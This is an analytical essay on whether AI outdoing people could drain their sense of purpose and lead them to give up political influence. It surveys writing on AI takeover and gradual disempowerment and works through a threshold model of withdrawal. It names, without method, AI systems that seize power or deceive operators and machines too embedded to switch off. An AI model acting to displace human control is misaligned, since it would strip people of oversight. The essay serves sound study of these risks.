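# Loss of meaning and hopelessness as a non-violent route to human disempowerment by AI

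## What the claim says and the terms it needs

One account of how people could lose control of their future to artificial intelligence (AI) requires neither violence nor poverty. AI systems come to do nearly everything better than people can, and people conclude that their own efforts make no difference. They gradually stop voting, organising and running institutions, until machines, or the few people who still take part, make the decisions that govern their lives. This account is less familiar than most, which involve machines that seize power, deceive their operators or make human labour worthless. It combines a psychological prediction that being outdone takes away purpose with a political prediction that people without purpose give up their influence, and either could be true without the other.

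In a hypothetical case, a woman of fifty has translated technical manuals for most of her working life. AI now translates them better, in seconds, and a public dividend fully replaces her salary. She can still translate, but nobody will read the result. Her daughter asks an AI model, rather than her, about school and illness. She has a seat on the local water board, which adopts AI recommendations that none of its members could improve. She has stopped going to its meetings, and she didn't vote in the last election. She no longer has any say in what happens around her, though nobody took it from her.

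### Disempowerment and the routes to it

Whether the translator has lost power depends on what losing power means. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three conditions that "disempowerment" can cover. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming social ties and constructing a life with meaning. Disenfranchisement means that humanity lacks influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, so that neither a democratic vote nor a human dictator determines where society goes. The loss-of-meaning claim is that something close to incapacitation leads towards disenfranchisement without domination. Here, "disempowerment" means a lasting loss of people's ability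 to shape the decisions and institutions that govern their lives, which is closest to disenfranchisement.

The claim concerns lasting disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, counts disempowerment as existential only if people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic means of restoring it. Both conditions could hold while people are healthy and prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not by itself meet them, because people may still be able to overrule or replace a system and may keep institutions that can revise the arrangement.

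The same analysis uses two quantities to separate the present state from the prospects. H<sub>agency</sub>(t), which runs from 0 to 1, is how much effective influence people have at time t. Q<sub>agency</sub> is the probability that they avoid permanent loss, given that some hazardous process is under way. A generation that has stopped voting has a low H, but Q may still be high if the ballots, the courts and the knowledge of how to use them survive, because the next generation can start using them again. Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for either quantity, so the notation is useful only for sorting claims.

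It does expose a gap in the translator's story, because she could still go to the next meeting. Bales treats power over others as an ability that someone has whether or not they exercise it. If influence works the same way, she still has hers and isn't using it. Withdrawal becomes disempowerment only if something then takes that ability away. Skills might decay until no member of the board can judge a recommendation. The board might close, or its rules might change, without anyone objecting.

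Leverage is the influence people have because economies, states and armies need their labour, taxes and consent. Participation is using that leverage, by voting, organising, striking, bargaining or running institutions. People can lose influence by force, when AI systems or a small group that commands them seize control. They can also lose it because their leverage shrinks. For example, a government that draws its revenue from automated firms has less reason to heed its citizens, a worry central to the gradual disempowerment thesis. The loss-of-meaning claim describes a third route, in which people keep their leverage but lose the will to use it.

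Disempowerment through hopelessness requires less of AI systems than a takeover does. Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment by takeover depend on AI systems whose goals reach far in time and scale, and he considers the existing arguments that AI will have such goals speculative. A system with no goals of its own could still discourage the translator, so the claim depends instead on assumptions about people.

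In practice the routes will be hard to tell apart. Suppose the translator belonged to a union that could no longer strike because no employer needed its members. Her apathy would then be a realistic response to power she had already lost. An observer would see her no longer taking part in either case, which is why it matters so much to the claim whether the apathy or the loss of power came first.

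### Meaning, purpose, mattering and hope

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) covers part of this claim under the name "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for life's purpose. These are futures in which people are safe and comfortable but adrift, because AI outperforms them at every activity that used to give life meaning. The paper treats the loss of purpose as the harm and does not claim that it would also make people lose their influence. That further claim needs separate evidence.

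Meaning in life is the feeling that one's life makes sense, has a direction and matters. Psychologists measure it by questionnaire, and *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* reports a tentative consensus that it has three parts, called coherence, purpose and mattering. Coherence is understanding one's life as a connected whole, and purpose is having aims worth pursuing. Some researchers use mattering to mean the value a life has to the person living it, while others mean its importance in the wider universe. The sense relevant to AI falls between these two, and is the feeling that one's existence and contribution make a difference to others. *Better Later Than Never*, a paper on meaning in old age, suggests that people may struggle to feel that their lives matter if they do not believe they matter to anyone else.

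A person can lose one part of meaning and keep the others. The translator's life still makes sense to her as a story, and she still matters to her daughter, who loves her. But she has lost being needed and the aims that came with it. A single overall score for meaning might barely reflect that loss, and *Spanish Validation of the Multidimensional Existential Meaning Scale* favours questionnaires that score the dimensions separately. Large surveys seldom have room for such questionnaires. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 22 countries, asks people how far they agree with the statement "I understand my purpose in life", which *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* presents as one indicator of purpose.

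Hopelessness is the expectation that things will go badly and that nothing one does will change them. *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, a study of feelings about climate change, divides it into negative expectations, a sense of helplessness and blocked pursuit of a goal. A person can have purpose without hope, like a campaigner who believes the cause is lost. A person can also have hope without purpose, which is a problem for the claim. If AI governs well and pays the dividend on time, the translator may expect the future to go well even though nothing she does will change it. Evidence about how despairing people behave may therefore be a poor guide to how comfortable, superfluous people would behave.

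Life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life, can rise while meaning falls. The standard example comes from comparisons between countries. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener (2014) used polling data from 132 nations and found that satisfaction was substantially higher in wealthy nations but meaning was higher in poor ones, in part because people in poor nations were more religious. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 202,898 people. People in many developed countries reported more financial security and better life evaluations, but often less meaning. The researchers call the pattern descriptive and do not claim that wealth lowers meaning.

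The example is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the result may depend on how the survey question is worded. In *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026) compared two questions from the same survey. One asks people to place their life on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, and the other asks directly how satisfied they are. The two may measure subtly different things, so a pattern found with one need not hold for the other. On the direct question, VanderWeele and colleagues report that Indonesia, a middle-income country, scored highest of the 22 countries, and it also scored highest on meaning and purpose. Second, a pattern across countries may not hold for individuals. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a synthesis of earlier findings, reports that individuals who find more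 meaning also tend to be more satisfied, while the correlation between national averages was negative, at −0.33. National averages therefore cannot be used to predict what happens to one person who becomes comfortable and idle. They do show that a population's contentment does not prove that it has a sense of purpose, so surveys of life under AI will need to measure both.

### What a job gives besides pay

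The best-known theory of why work matters to people beyond the money comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who had studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed in the Great Depression. She called income the manifest function of employment, the one people name when someone asks why they work. Employment also has latent functions, which nobody designed it to have. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, set out the five:

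- Time structure. School and then work impose a rhythm on the day, the week and the year. People grow so used to it that few can build one for themselves when it collapses, and free time becomes what the Marienthal researchers called a "tragic gift".
- Social contact. A job brings regular dealings with people outside the family and widens a person's horizon.
- Shared goals, or in Jahoda's phrase collective purpose. Workers take part in something larger than themselves and feel useful to others.
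- Status. Almost any job earns more respect than unemployment does.
- Regular activity. Jahoda thought that people tend towards idleness unless goals from outside push them to act.

She held that these meet deep needs and that only employment supplies enough of them. Hobbies and volunteering help but cannot replace it, because people don't have to do them to earn a living. On her theory, paying people whom AI has replaced would restore their lost income but also remove the pressure that gets them out of the house.

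Paul and colleagues tested the theory by pooling 106 studies. They expressed differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure an effect against the normal spread of scores, so that they could compare studies that used different questionnaires. Unemployed people scored lower than employed people on all five functions. The gap was widest for status (0.94 SD) and narrowest for social contact (0.39), with collective purpose at 0.45. Together, the five functions and income accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in mental health. Income was the strongest predictor of the six, slightly ahead of collective purpose, so Jahoda had underrated its importance. Because the analysis used one measurement from each study, it cannot show how much of the gap arose because job loss caused deprivation and how much because people already in difficulty were more likely to be out of work.

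Retired people are the closest match to the translator in these data, since they have an income but no job. They lacked the latent functions about as much as unemployed people did, with a gap from employed people of 0.70 SD overall and 1.05 SD for social contact. Their gap in status was only 0.16 SD, presumably because retirement is an accepted reason for not working. If AI made not working normal, the loss of status might be much milder than studies of unemployment suggest, but the loss of social contact and shared goals might be just as severe.

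### The five links

Put in order, the claim is a chain with five links, each of which can break.

1. AI does what people did. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use them. Capability is still some way from replacement, and the same caution applies to automation exposure, an estimate of how far robots or AI can do the tasks of a job or a place. High exposure does not show that anyone lost a job.
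2. People lose purpose. This requires that purpose depended on being needed or on being good at something relative to others, and that family, faith, play or new kinds of work do not fill the space.
3. They become hopeless. Lost purpose has to harden into an expectation that nothing they do will change how things go.
4. They withdraw from the work, politics and institutions through which they hold influence. Anger is the obvious alternative, since people who feel useless may also revolt.
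5. They lose influence and find it hard to recover. Others must fill the vacated places, and the way back must close or at least narrow.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is made up, but the calculation shows why strong evidence for one link, say that unemployment harms mental health, is not equally strong evidence for the whole chain. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about every route to catastrophe. Causation may also run the other way, since people who have already lost influence have good reason to feel hopeless. Illness or poverty can also cause both the despair and the withdrawal.

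No single method covers all five links. Researchers can use theory to work out what should follow from what, and which observation would count against it, but not how strong an effect is. Experiments are the best way to test cause and effect, because researchers can assign work or money at random and see whether people's sense of purpose changes. However, they can do this only on a modest scale and for a limited time, and they cannot make a whole society redundant. Observational studies can follow real job losses over many years, but people who lose jobs differ beforehand from people who keep them. Surveys measure how many people say they lack purpose or hope, and repeated surveys show whether the number is growing, but not why. Only case histories of communities or professions that lost their role can trace the whole sequence. However, historians tend to pick these cases because something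 dramatic happened, and hunger, disease or conquest often arrived at the same time as the loss of role. A community that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover after sixty, so the claim that people could never regain their influence has to rest on an argument about what would stop them.

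## The argument that lost purpose could cost people their influence

Writers have worried for almost a century that machines would leave people with nothing worth doing, and for several decades that machines would leave them without power. The two worries often appear close together, sometimes on the same page, but most of these writers treat lost purpose either as bad in itself or as something that sets in after people have lost control, rather than as a cause of that loss.

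### Lost purpose as a harm in itself

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that, barring important wars and large population growth, living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. The struggle for subsistence, which he called the economic problem, would be more or less over. Keynes had mixed feelings about this. He believed evolution had shaped human impulses for that struggle, so its end would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". People would have to drop, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown".

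He thought he already saw it among the rich. Wives of well-to-do men no longer needed to cook, clean and mend, and many had found nothing they enjoyed more. People with an independent income but no duties or ties had mostly failed, in his view, to use their freedom well. He still expected everyone else to manage better with practice, and suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week while they learned.

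All of this concerns how people would feel and spend their days. Keynes did not ask whether aimless people would lose political influence, and his own example counts against the idea that they would. The idle rich of 1930 may have been as aimless as he thought, but they had far more influence than the busy poor because their influence came from what they owned and took little effort to keep. Aimlessness endangers people's influence only where that influence depends on their doing something, as it does for anyone whose influence comes from a vote, a union or a skill.

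Ninety years later, Ziesche and Yampolskiy gave the worry a name. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, they coined the term "i-risk" for undesirable scenarios in which people, and perhaps other minds, can no longer pursue their individual ikigai, or reason to live. They intended it as a third category alongside x-risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and s-risk, the risk of severe and lasting suffering. In an Ikigai Podcast episode, *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*, Ziesche said he wanted the new category because people could survive without suffering and still lack something if they had no purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about the same predicament.

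A second paper by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, examines the mechanism in more detail. It separates the feeling that life is worth living from the activities that produce it, which AI threatens. Automation had mostly removed monotonous tasks, but systems that write, draw and compose could also take over the creative work that many people regard as their reason to get up in the morning. People could still do this work for pleasure, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect them to find it frustrating when a machine does it much better and much faster. They have no figures for how many people this affects, so they suggest using the suicide rate, drug addiction and the number of *hikikomori*, people in Japan and elsewhere who withdraw from social life, as proxies.

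The last of these comes close to the claim that people without purpose give up their influence. But Ziesche and Yampolskiy treat withdrawal as a symptom that can be used to count the people who have lost their ikigai. They do not discuss what happens to the institutions those people leave.

As a remedy, they propose that AI should build virtual worlds full of things worth doing. Doctors could treat simulated patients, researchers could study the chemistry or history of invented planets, and teachers could instruct computer-generated characters. An AI system would use data about people's tastes to match each person with a suitable activity, and would praise them for how they carried it out. This might work if lost purpose is the whole of the harm, at least for people who don't mind that the patients are simulated. But it could make matters worse if the harm includes lost influence. The translator,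 for example, would have one more reason to miss the water board's meetings if she had an invented language to decipher and an appreciative audience of characters.

### Lost purpose as a result of lost control

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, introduced a wide public to the passage that people most often remember as making the causal argument. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

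Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases. In the first, people let the machines make their own decisions. They let machines decide more and more because the machines' decisions give better results, until the system is too complex for anyone to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. If the elite is kind, it gives everyone comfort and a wholesome hobby, but life becomes so purposeless that the elite has to alter people biologically or psychologically to keep them content.

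Purposelessness appears only in the second case, after the elite has taken charge. In the first, people give up control themselves because the machines' advice is good, and Kaczynski does not suggest that they feel hopeless or even unhappy. So the passage contains both drift and despair, but in separate futures, and the despair results from lost control. Joy also reports the calmer view of the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This answers the concern about unhappiness, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about drift, because people who got used to the changes would give up control more easily.

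Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, develops the drift into a full argument. He assumes an artificial general intelligence, a system that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks, that acts in humanity's best interests. In his scenario, people gradually let it make their decisions about food, work, partners and votes, because they get worse results when they decide for themselves. Firms and public bodies come to prefer its decisions to those of their own staff. People then lose skills through disuse, including critical thinking and the ability to care for one another. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them in their own interest, but with all of humanity under guardianship.

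Krook argues that a person who can no longer choose which goals to pursue would find that life had lost any coherent meaning. In his account, lost meaning follows from lost autonomy, as it does in Kaczynski's second case. He adds to the older worry by describing how the loss of autonomy could become permanent, since a public that has forgotten how to make decisions cannot easily take back control of them.

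Two of Krook's assumptions are in tension. He holds that no reward can adequately compensate people for lost autonomy, but also that it becomes illogical to decide for oneself and get a worse result. Someone who valued autonomy as highly as he does would have a strong reason to accept the worse result. His prediction can therefore come true only if most people value autonomy less than he thinks they should, or don't notice they are losing it. Lost purpose could contribute to this, though Krook does not argue that it does, because people with few aims of their own have less reason to mind who decides.

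### Institutions that serve people because they need them

The gradual disempowerment thesis, which Jan Kulveit and his co-authors put forward in 2025, focuses on institutions rather than people's minds. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the argument. Economies and governments tend to serve people's interests, roughly and with exceptions such as wars and pollution. They do so partly because of votes, consumer demand and their reliance on human labour and thinking. As AI systems replace people, that reliance shrinks and the institutions drift away from human interests. This drift can spread between institutions, for instance when automated firms use their wealth to sway a government. In the end people may permanently lose control of all of them.

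Competition drives the process. A financial firm adopts AI traders because they outperform human ones, and its rivals have to follow. A politician wins elections with the help of AI advisers. To the early adopters this feels like success. Later, a board of directors tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, or officials find that they don't understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them. 80,000 Hours considers the probability of this very uncertain. It says someone might not worry because advanced AI might help people solve the problem, or because a future under AI control might turn out nearly as good as any other.

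None of these steps requires people to lose hope. Ambitious, hopeful and busy people could bring about the same outcome, probably faster than apathetic people would. The argument comes closest to psychology in its account of culture, in which media companies use AI to make increasingly addictive content and so change what people want. The argument is related to the loss-of-meaning claim but also competes with it as an explanation. If losing leverage disempowers people whatever their state of mind, the loss-of-meaning claim may be unnecessary.

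*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contains all the elements of this argument. It lists the dangers he expects from very capable AI. Under economic dangers he includes a form of disempowerment in which wealth becomes so concentrated that a small group controls policy, while ordinary citizens "have no influence because they lack economic leverage". He argues that democracy rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. He discusses human purpose under a different heading, among the indirect effects of rapid progress. He thinks purpose can survive because it does not depend on being the best at anything, but that society must first stop tying self-worth to the production of economic value. In his closing pages he adds that job losses and concentrated wealth might provoke civil unrest, which would make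 the other dangers harder to handle.

Neither Amodei nor the other writers in this line of work argue that lost purpose causes people to lose influence. Keynes, Ziesche and Yampolskiy treat lost purpose as a harm in itself, Kaczynski and Krook treat it as a consequence of lost control, and the argument in Kulveit et al. does not depend on it. The claim that loss of meaning causes disempowerment therefore combines their arguments, and the step connecting them needs its own argument.

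### A threshold model of withdrawal

That step requires an explanation of how discouragement in some people could turn into withdrawal by nearly everyone. Threshold models are a standard sociological tool for this kind of problem. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers decisions with two options, such as whether to join a riot, where the advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must already have joined before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 per cent will wait until most of the crowd has started.

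If r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

If 60 per cent have joined, for example, the share in the next period is the share whose threshold is 60 per cent or less. The process runs until the share stops changing.

In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter calls it hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what the group does. The same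 warning applies to withdrawal, since many people may still care about politics in a country where hardly anyone votes.

He also proposed the model for strikes, voting and leaving a dull lecture, where everybody waits for enough others to go first. The model doesn't explain where people's thresholds come from.

A version for this question needs only a few quantities. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and are not estimates for any real society.

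- L is leverage, from 0 (nobody needs people's labour, taxes or consent) to 1 (everything depends on them).
- p is the share of people who participate.
- Influence is L × p, so unused leverage counts for nothing.
- h is how much of their real influence people believe they have. At h = 1 they judge it correctly, and at h = 0.5 they believe they have half of what they really have.

People take part if the influence they believe the public has reaches their personal threshold. That belief is h × L × p. Suppose that thresholds run evenly from 0 to 0.5, so that the most reluctant person joins once the public's influence appears to reach 0.5. The share of people whose threshold lies at or below any value x is then 2x, up to a maximum of everyone, and next period's participation is

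p(t + 1) = the smaller of 1 and 2hLp(t).

If 2hL is above 1, participation grows each period until everyone takes part, and if it is below 1, participation shrinks towards zero. Three cases, each starting with half of the people taking part, show the possible outcomes.

| Leverage (L) | Belief (h) | 2hL | p after 1 period | p after 5 | p after 10 | Influence after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
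| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

With high leverage and accurate beliefs, half the public has an influence of 0.45. Nine in ten people have a threshold no higher than that, so they take part next time, and everyone takes part after that.

When leverage is 0.4, the same half of the public has an influence of 0.2, which makes taking part worthwhile for only four people in ten. As people drop out, influence falls further, and more people find that taking part isn't worth it. The loss of leverage starts this decline, but the public would still have an influence of 0.4 if everyone kept taking part. Instead it ends up with almost none, even though nobody is mistaken about anything.

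The last row isolates the loss-of-meaning claim. Leverage is as high as in the first case, and the only difference is that people believe they have half the influence they really have. When half the public takes part, its real influence is 0.45 but people think it is 0.225, so only 45 per cent take part next time. The lower turnout reduces their real influence, which reduces their believed influence again. At this level of leverage, if people believe they have less than about 56 per cent of their real influence, participation keeps shrinking and their false belief that they are powerless gradually becomes true.

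Hopelessness consists of two expectations, but the model includes only the belief that nothing one does will change things, which enters through h. The model therefore treats a comfortable person who believes this the same as someone in despair. Whether h really falls when machines outdo people is an empirical question. The relevant evidence includes experiments on learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after a period when effort made no difference.

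Lost purpose can also reduce participation without any false belief. People who have few aims of their own gain less from shaping public decisions, so they should require more influence before they take part, which means higher thresholds. If thresholds ran from 0 to 1 and people judged their influence correctly, participation at a leverage of 0.9 would shrink by a tenth each period, as in the third case. Turnout would look the same in both cases, so an observer would have to ask people whether they had stopped believing that they could change anything or had stopped wanting to.

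The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that people respond to the influence of the public as a whole, but a voter might reasonably decide that a single vote changes almost nothing and leave the effort to others. It also assumes that a quiet public has no influence, but a government that fears an uprising may look after people who haven't voted in years. Finally, it assumes that nobody takes part regardless of how much influence the public has. If a tenth of people always voted and organised, out of duty or habit, while the rest behaved as before, participation in the third case would settle at about 53 per cent instead of falling to zero, and influence at about 0.47. In the second case, participation would settle at about 36 per cent. Participation would therefore collapse completely only if these committed people gave up too, which is a much stronger condition than widespread discouragement.

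### The objection that loss of meaning is idle

The gradual disempowerment thesis suggests a simple objection to this argument. Influence is L × p, so if leverage (L) falls to zero, influence does too, whatever people feel. At a leverage of 0.05, even a fully mobilised population with a strong sense of purpose has an influence of only 0.05. If AI systems do the work, in effect pay the taxes and staff the army, then people lose their influence because nobody needs them. Their hopelessness reflects their situation accurately but does not cause the loss of influence.

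The objection is right about the end state. If people eventually lose their leverage and nothing replaces it, they end up powerless whether or not they have hope, and a campaign to restore their sense of purpose would not help.

But leverage takes time to disappear, and what people do in the meantime can affect where they end up. Workers at a factory that will automate in five years can still stop production today, so they can demand pensions, a share of the company or seats on its board. Once the machines arrive, they will have no leverage to demand anything. If they become convinced now that they have already lost, they will end up with none of these things because they gave up while they still had leverage. Similarly, a whole population could use its remaining leverage to secure rights or property that last longer than the leverage does. Hopelessness does the most harm in this interval,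 when people can already see the machines overtaking them but the economy still runs on human work. Amodei thought in January 2026 that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs, although he predicted that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If he is roughly right about both, the interval has begun and may be short.

Most proposals for preventing gradual disempowerment also depend on an active public. 80,000 Hours lists several, including taxes on AI revenue, rules that require human oversight, and stronger democratic processes. Powerful firms have reasons to resist some of these, and legislatures seldom pass measures that such firms oppose when voters have stopped paying attention.

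The objector can fairly reply that rights won with leverage may not survive without it. A constitution protects people only if someone is willing to enforce it. If Amodei is right that democracy depends on the economy's need for people, a charter of human rights signed in the last years of that need might later be ignored, as many treaties have been after the balance of power changed. Pensioners and young children keep their rights although no employer needs them, but they live among working adults who are needed and who care about them, so their case proves little about a world in which nobody is needed.

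The disagreement depends on whether people can exchange their leverage for something durable. Promises seem the weakest thing to ask for. Ownership of the machines, or physical control over whether they run, seems stronger because it is itself a form of leverage and does not depend on anyone needing human labour. Keynes's idle rich kept their influence this way. Hopelessness during the interval could make a permanent difference only if such an exchange is possible. Otherwise it just brings forward a loss that was coming anyway, and the objection succeeds.

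People might also miss their chance for reasons other than hopelessness, which supports the objector. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, firms and politicians hand over control because each of them gains by it, and voters might do the same while feeling optimistic. The reply shows that hopelessness can matter, but not how much of the danger it accounts for.

### Anger

People who believe they have become useless may be furious, and angry people often act when they would stay home if they weighed the consequences. In Granovetter's terms, anger lowers thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revise his work in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* and point out that the model extends readily from calculating individuals to waves of emotion among people who differ in how easily they become excited.

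If anger narrows the range of thresholds in the illustration from 0–0.5 to 0–0.3, participation grows whenever h × L is above 0.3. It was 0.4 in the second case and 0.45 in the third, so in both cases participation now climbs until everyone is involved, instead of falling. Leverage hasn't changed, and in the third case people still believe in only half of their influence, but they are readier to act on it. On these numbers, a fairly modest amount of anger outweighs a serious amount of hopelessness, so anyone who predicts mass withdrawal has to explain why people would be sad rather than angry.

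Comfort may explain why people who lose their role would withdraw rather than revolt. A generous public dividend removes the most common reasons for anger but gives nobody a reason to take part. Whether people have someone to blame also matters. A worker whose employer closes a plant can picket the employer, but a translator who loses her readers to a system that serves them better may find it hard to say who wronged her. The evidence on revolt and withdrawal has to determine which response is more common among people who have actually lost their role.

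Anger isn't a cure for disempowerment either, because institutions such as water boards need people to help run them, and rioting doesn't do that. Amodei expects a public backlash against AI and thinks it could act as a corrective, but he complains that much of it is aimed at things he considers minor, such as data centres' water use. Anger also achieves less when people lack leverage. Workers can't put financial pressure on an employer by striking if it doesn't need them, however many take part.

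### What would make the collapse irreversible

In the model as it stands, withdrawal caused by hopelessness alone is easy to reverse. After ten periods of the third case, only 17 per cent of people still take part. If people then regain an accurate view of their influence, participation rises to 31 per cent in the first period, 56 per cent in the second and 100 per cent in the third. Recovery is this quick because leverage stayed at 0.9 throughout.

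A public in which nobody takes part might still recover. In Granovetter's original version, people act only when their thresholds are met, so a group without an instigator never starts, however much its members want to act. Macy and Evtushenko let people drop out after joining, and gave each person a small chance of acting before the threshold was met or of failing to act afterwards. In one of their settings, such slips happened about 3 per cent of the time on average. That was enough to start action in groups that had seemed permanently stuck, which they call spontaneous instigation, and the effect was more pronounced in larger groups. They suggest that something similar may help explain political surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. These are simulations, and the historical examples are only suggestions, but they give a reason to doubt that public inaction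 would last on its own.

The loss therefore lasts only if leverage itself falls while people are not using it. Suppose leverage drops from 0.9 to 0.4 during the years of withdrawal. When people recover their confidence, 2hL is only 0.8, so participation keeps shrinking even though everyone now sees the situation correctly, and the third case has become the second. In this illustration, renewed confidence can restore participation only while leverage is above 0.5, whether or not anyone notices when it falls below that level. After that, only lower thresholds, from anger or a new sense of duty, could bring people back.

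People's leverage might fall during that time simply because AI keeps improving, in which case withdrawal contributes only because people don't use their leverage while they have it. But withdrawal could also make leverage fall faster, as it might on the translator's water board, if people lose skills and nobody opposes changes to the rules. Kaczynski's point about dependence adds another way to lose leverage, since people who could vote to switch off a system will not do so if their food supply runs on it.

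These processes differ in how hard they are to reverse. People can relearn skills if books, teachers and time remain, and a later legislature can restore a rule that an earlier one dropped. Dependence is harder to reverse because every attempt makes people worse off at first. Recovery would be hardest if those who control the machines no longer needed anyone's consent and could stop the first few people who tried to organise, since any recovery depends on such people. By then, though, force would be keeping people out of power, and the loss of meaning would at most have contributed to their losing it.

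## Whether being outdone by machines takes meaning away

The second step in the argument is that people lose purpose when machines outdo them. Philosophers have mostly examined this claim by assuming that everything else about AI goes well. If people still lack purpose when nobody is poor, ill or oppressed, the most likely reason is that nobody needs them.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. He calls the resulting world "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Most of the book rests on a distinction between shallow and deep redundancy, which Hammerton (2024) explains in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. Shallow redundancy means that machines do virtually all paid work. Deep redundancy means that people have no practical reason to make any effort,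 even for their own benefit. For example, people don't need to exercise if tiny robots can condition their bodies during sleep, and they don't need to study if an AI system can edit knowledge into their brains.

Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy if they developed a leisure culture that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation, and to use these to improve themselves. A retired engineer who takes up the violin already lives this way. Deep redundancy would be harder for her, because she could have the skill installed overnight and would know as she practised that she didn't need to.

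Bostrom is still optimistic. People with enhanced minds could have far more intense experiences of beauty and pleasure than anyone has now. AI could also set them engaging challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. But on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and redundant people can't. Bostrom replies that a person might also find meaning by loving and appreciating the good things around them, and develops a theory of meaning that allows this. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor explains how to weigh rich experience against a shortage of meaning.

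If Bostrom is right about appreciation, the second link need not hold even in the most extreme case, since people could be wholly redundant and still have meaningful lives. But this would not protect their influence, because a person who finds meaning in admiring a well-run world has no more reason to sit on a water board than a person in despair does. Bostrom also assumes that people have already dealt with the political challenges of AI, so his utopia isn't evidence about how they would deal with them.

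### Being the best and being needed

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman writes that since ChatGPT appeared, he has had fits of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone may lose their job. He concludes that this dread is mostly unjustified.

Lederman begins with discovery, which he grew up believing was one of the best things a life could contain. Only one expedition can be the first to reach the South Pole, and machines might make every remaining discovery before people do. But if it turned out that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, and that being first doesn't matter in itself.

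The example shows that a person can come second and still make a difference, but not that a person can be dispensable without losing anything. Fleming saved lives because the aliens had kept their penicillin to themselves. If they had been about to hand it over the following week, he would have saved only a week's worth of patients, and he might well have felt differently about his work.

Lederman comes closer to dispensability when he discusses service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks service is good in itself and that its end would be a real loss, but he denies that the loss would outweigh everything else. He argues that most jobs are bad, citing Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who cycled to Tibet and wrote a popular post in praise of "lying flat". He also thinks that someone who regretted the end of disease because it left nobody to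 rescue would be a narcissist. He compares his own feelings to those of villagers in the Italian Alps, who mourn their dying dialects but don't wish to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

Amodei responds to this kind of dread by arguing that purpose doesn't depend on being the best at anything. Lederman quotes an older remark by Amodei that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. Lederman's own career supports Amodei's argument, since he describes his work as a backwater and himself as no star, but still finds the work meaningful. Nearly everyone is in the same position, so if purpose required being the best, hardly anyone would ever have had it.

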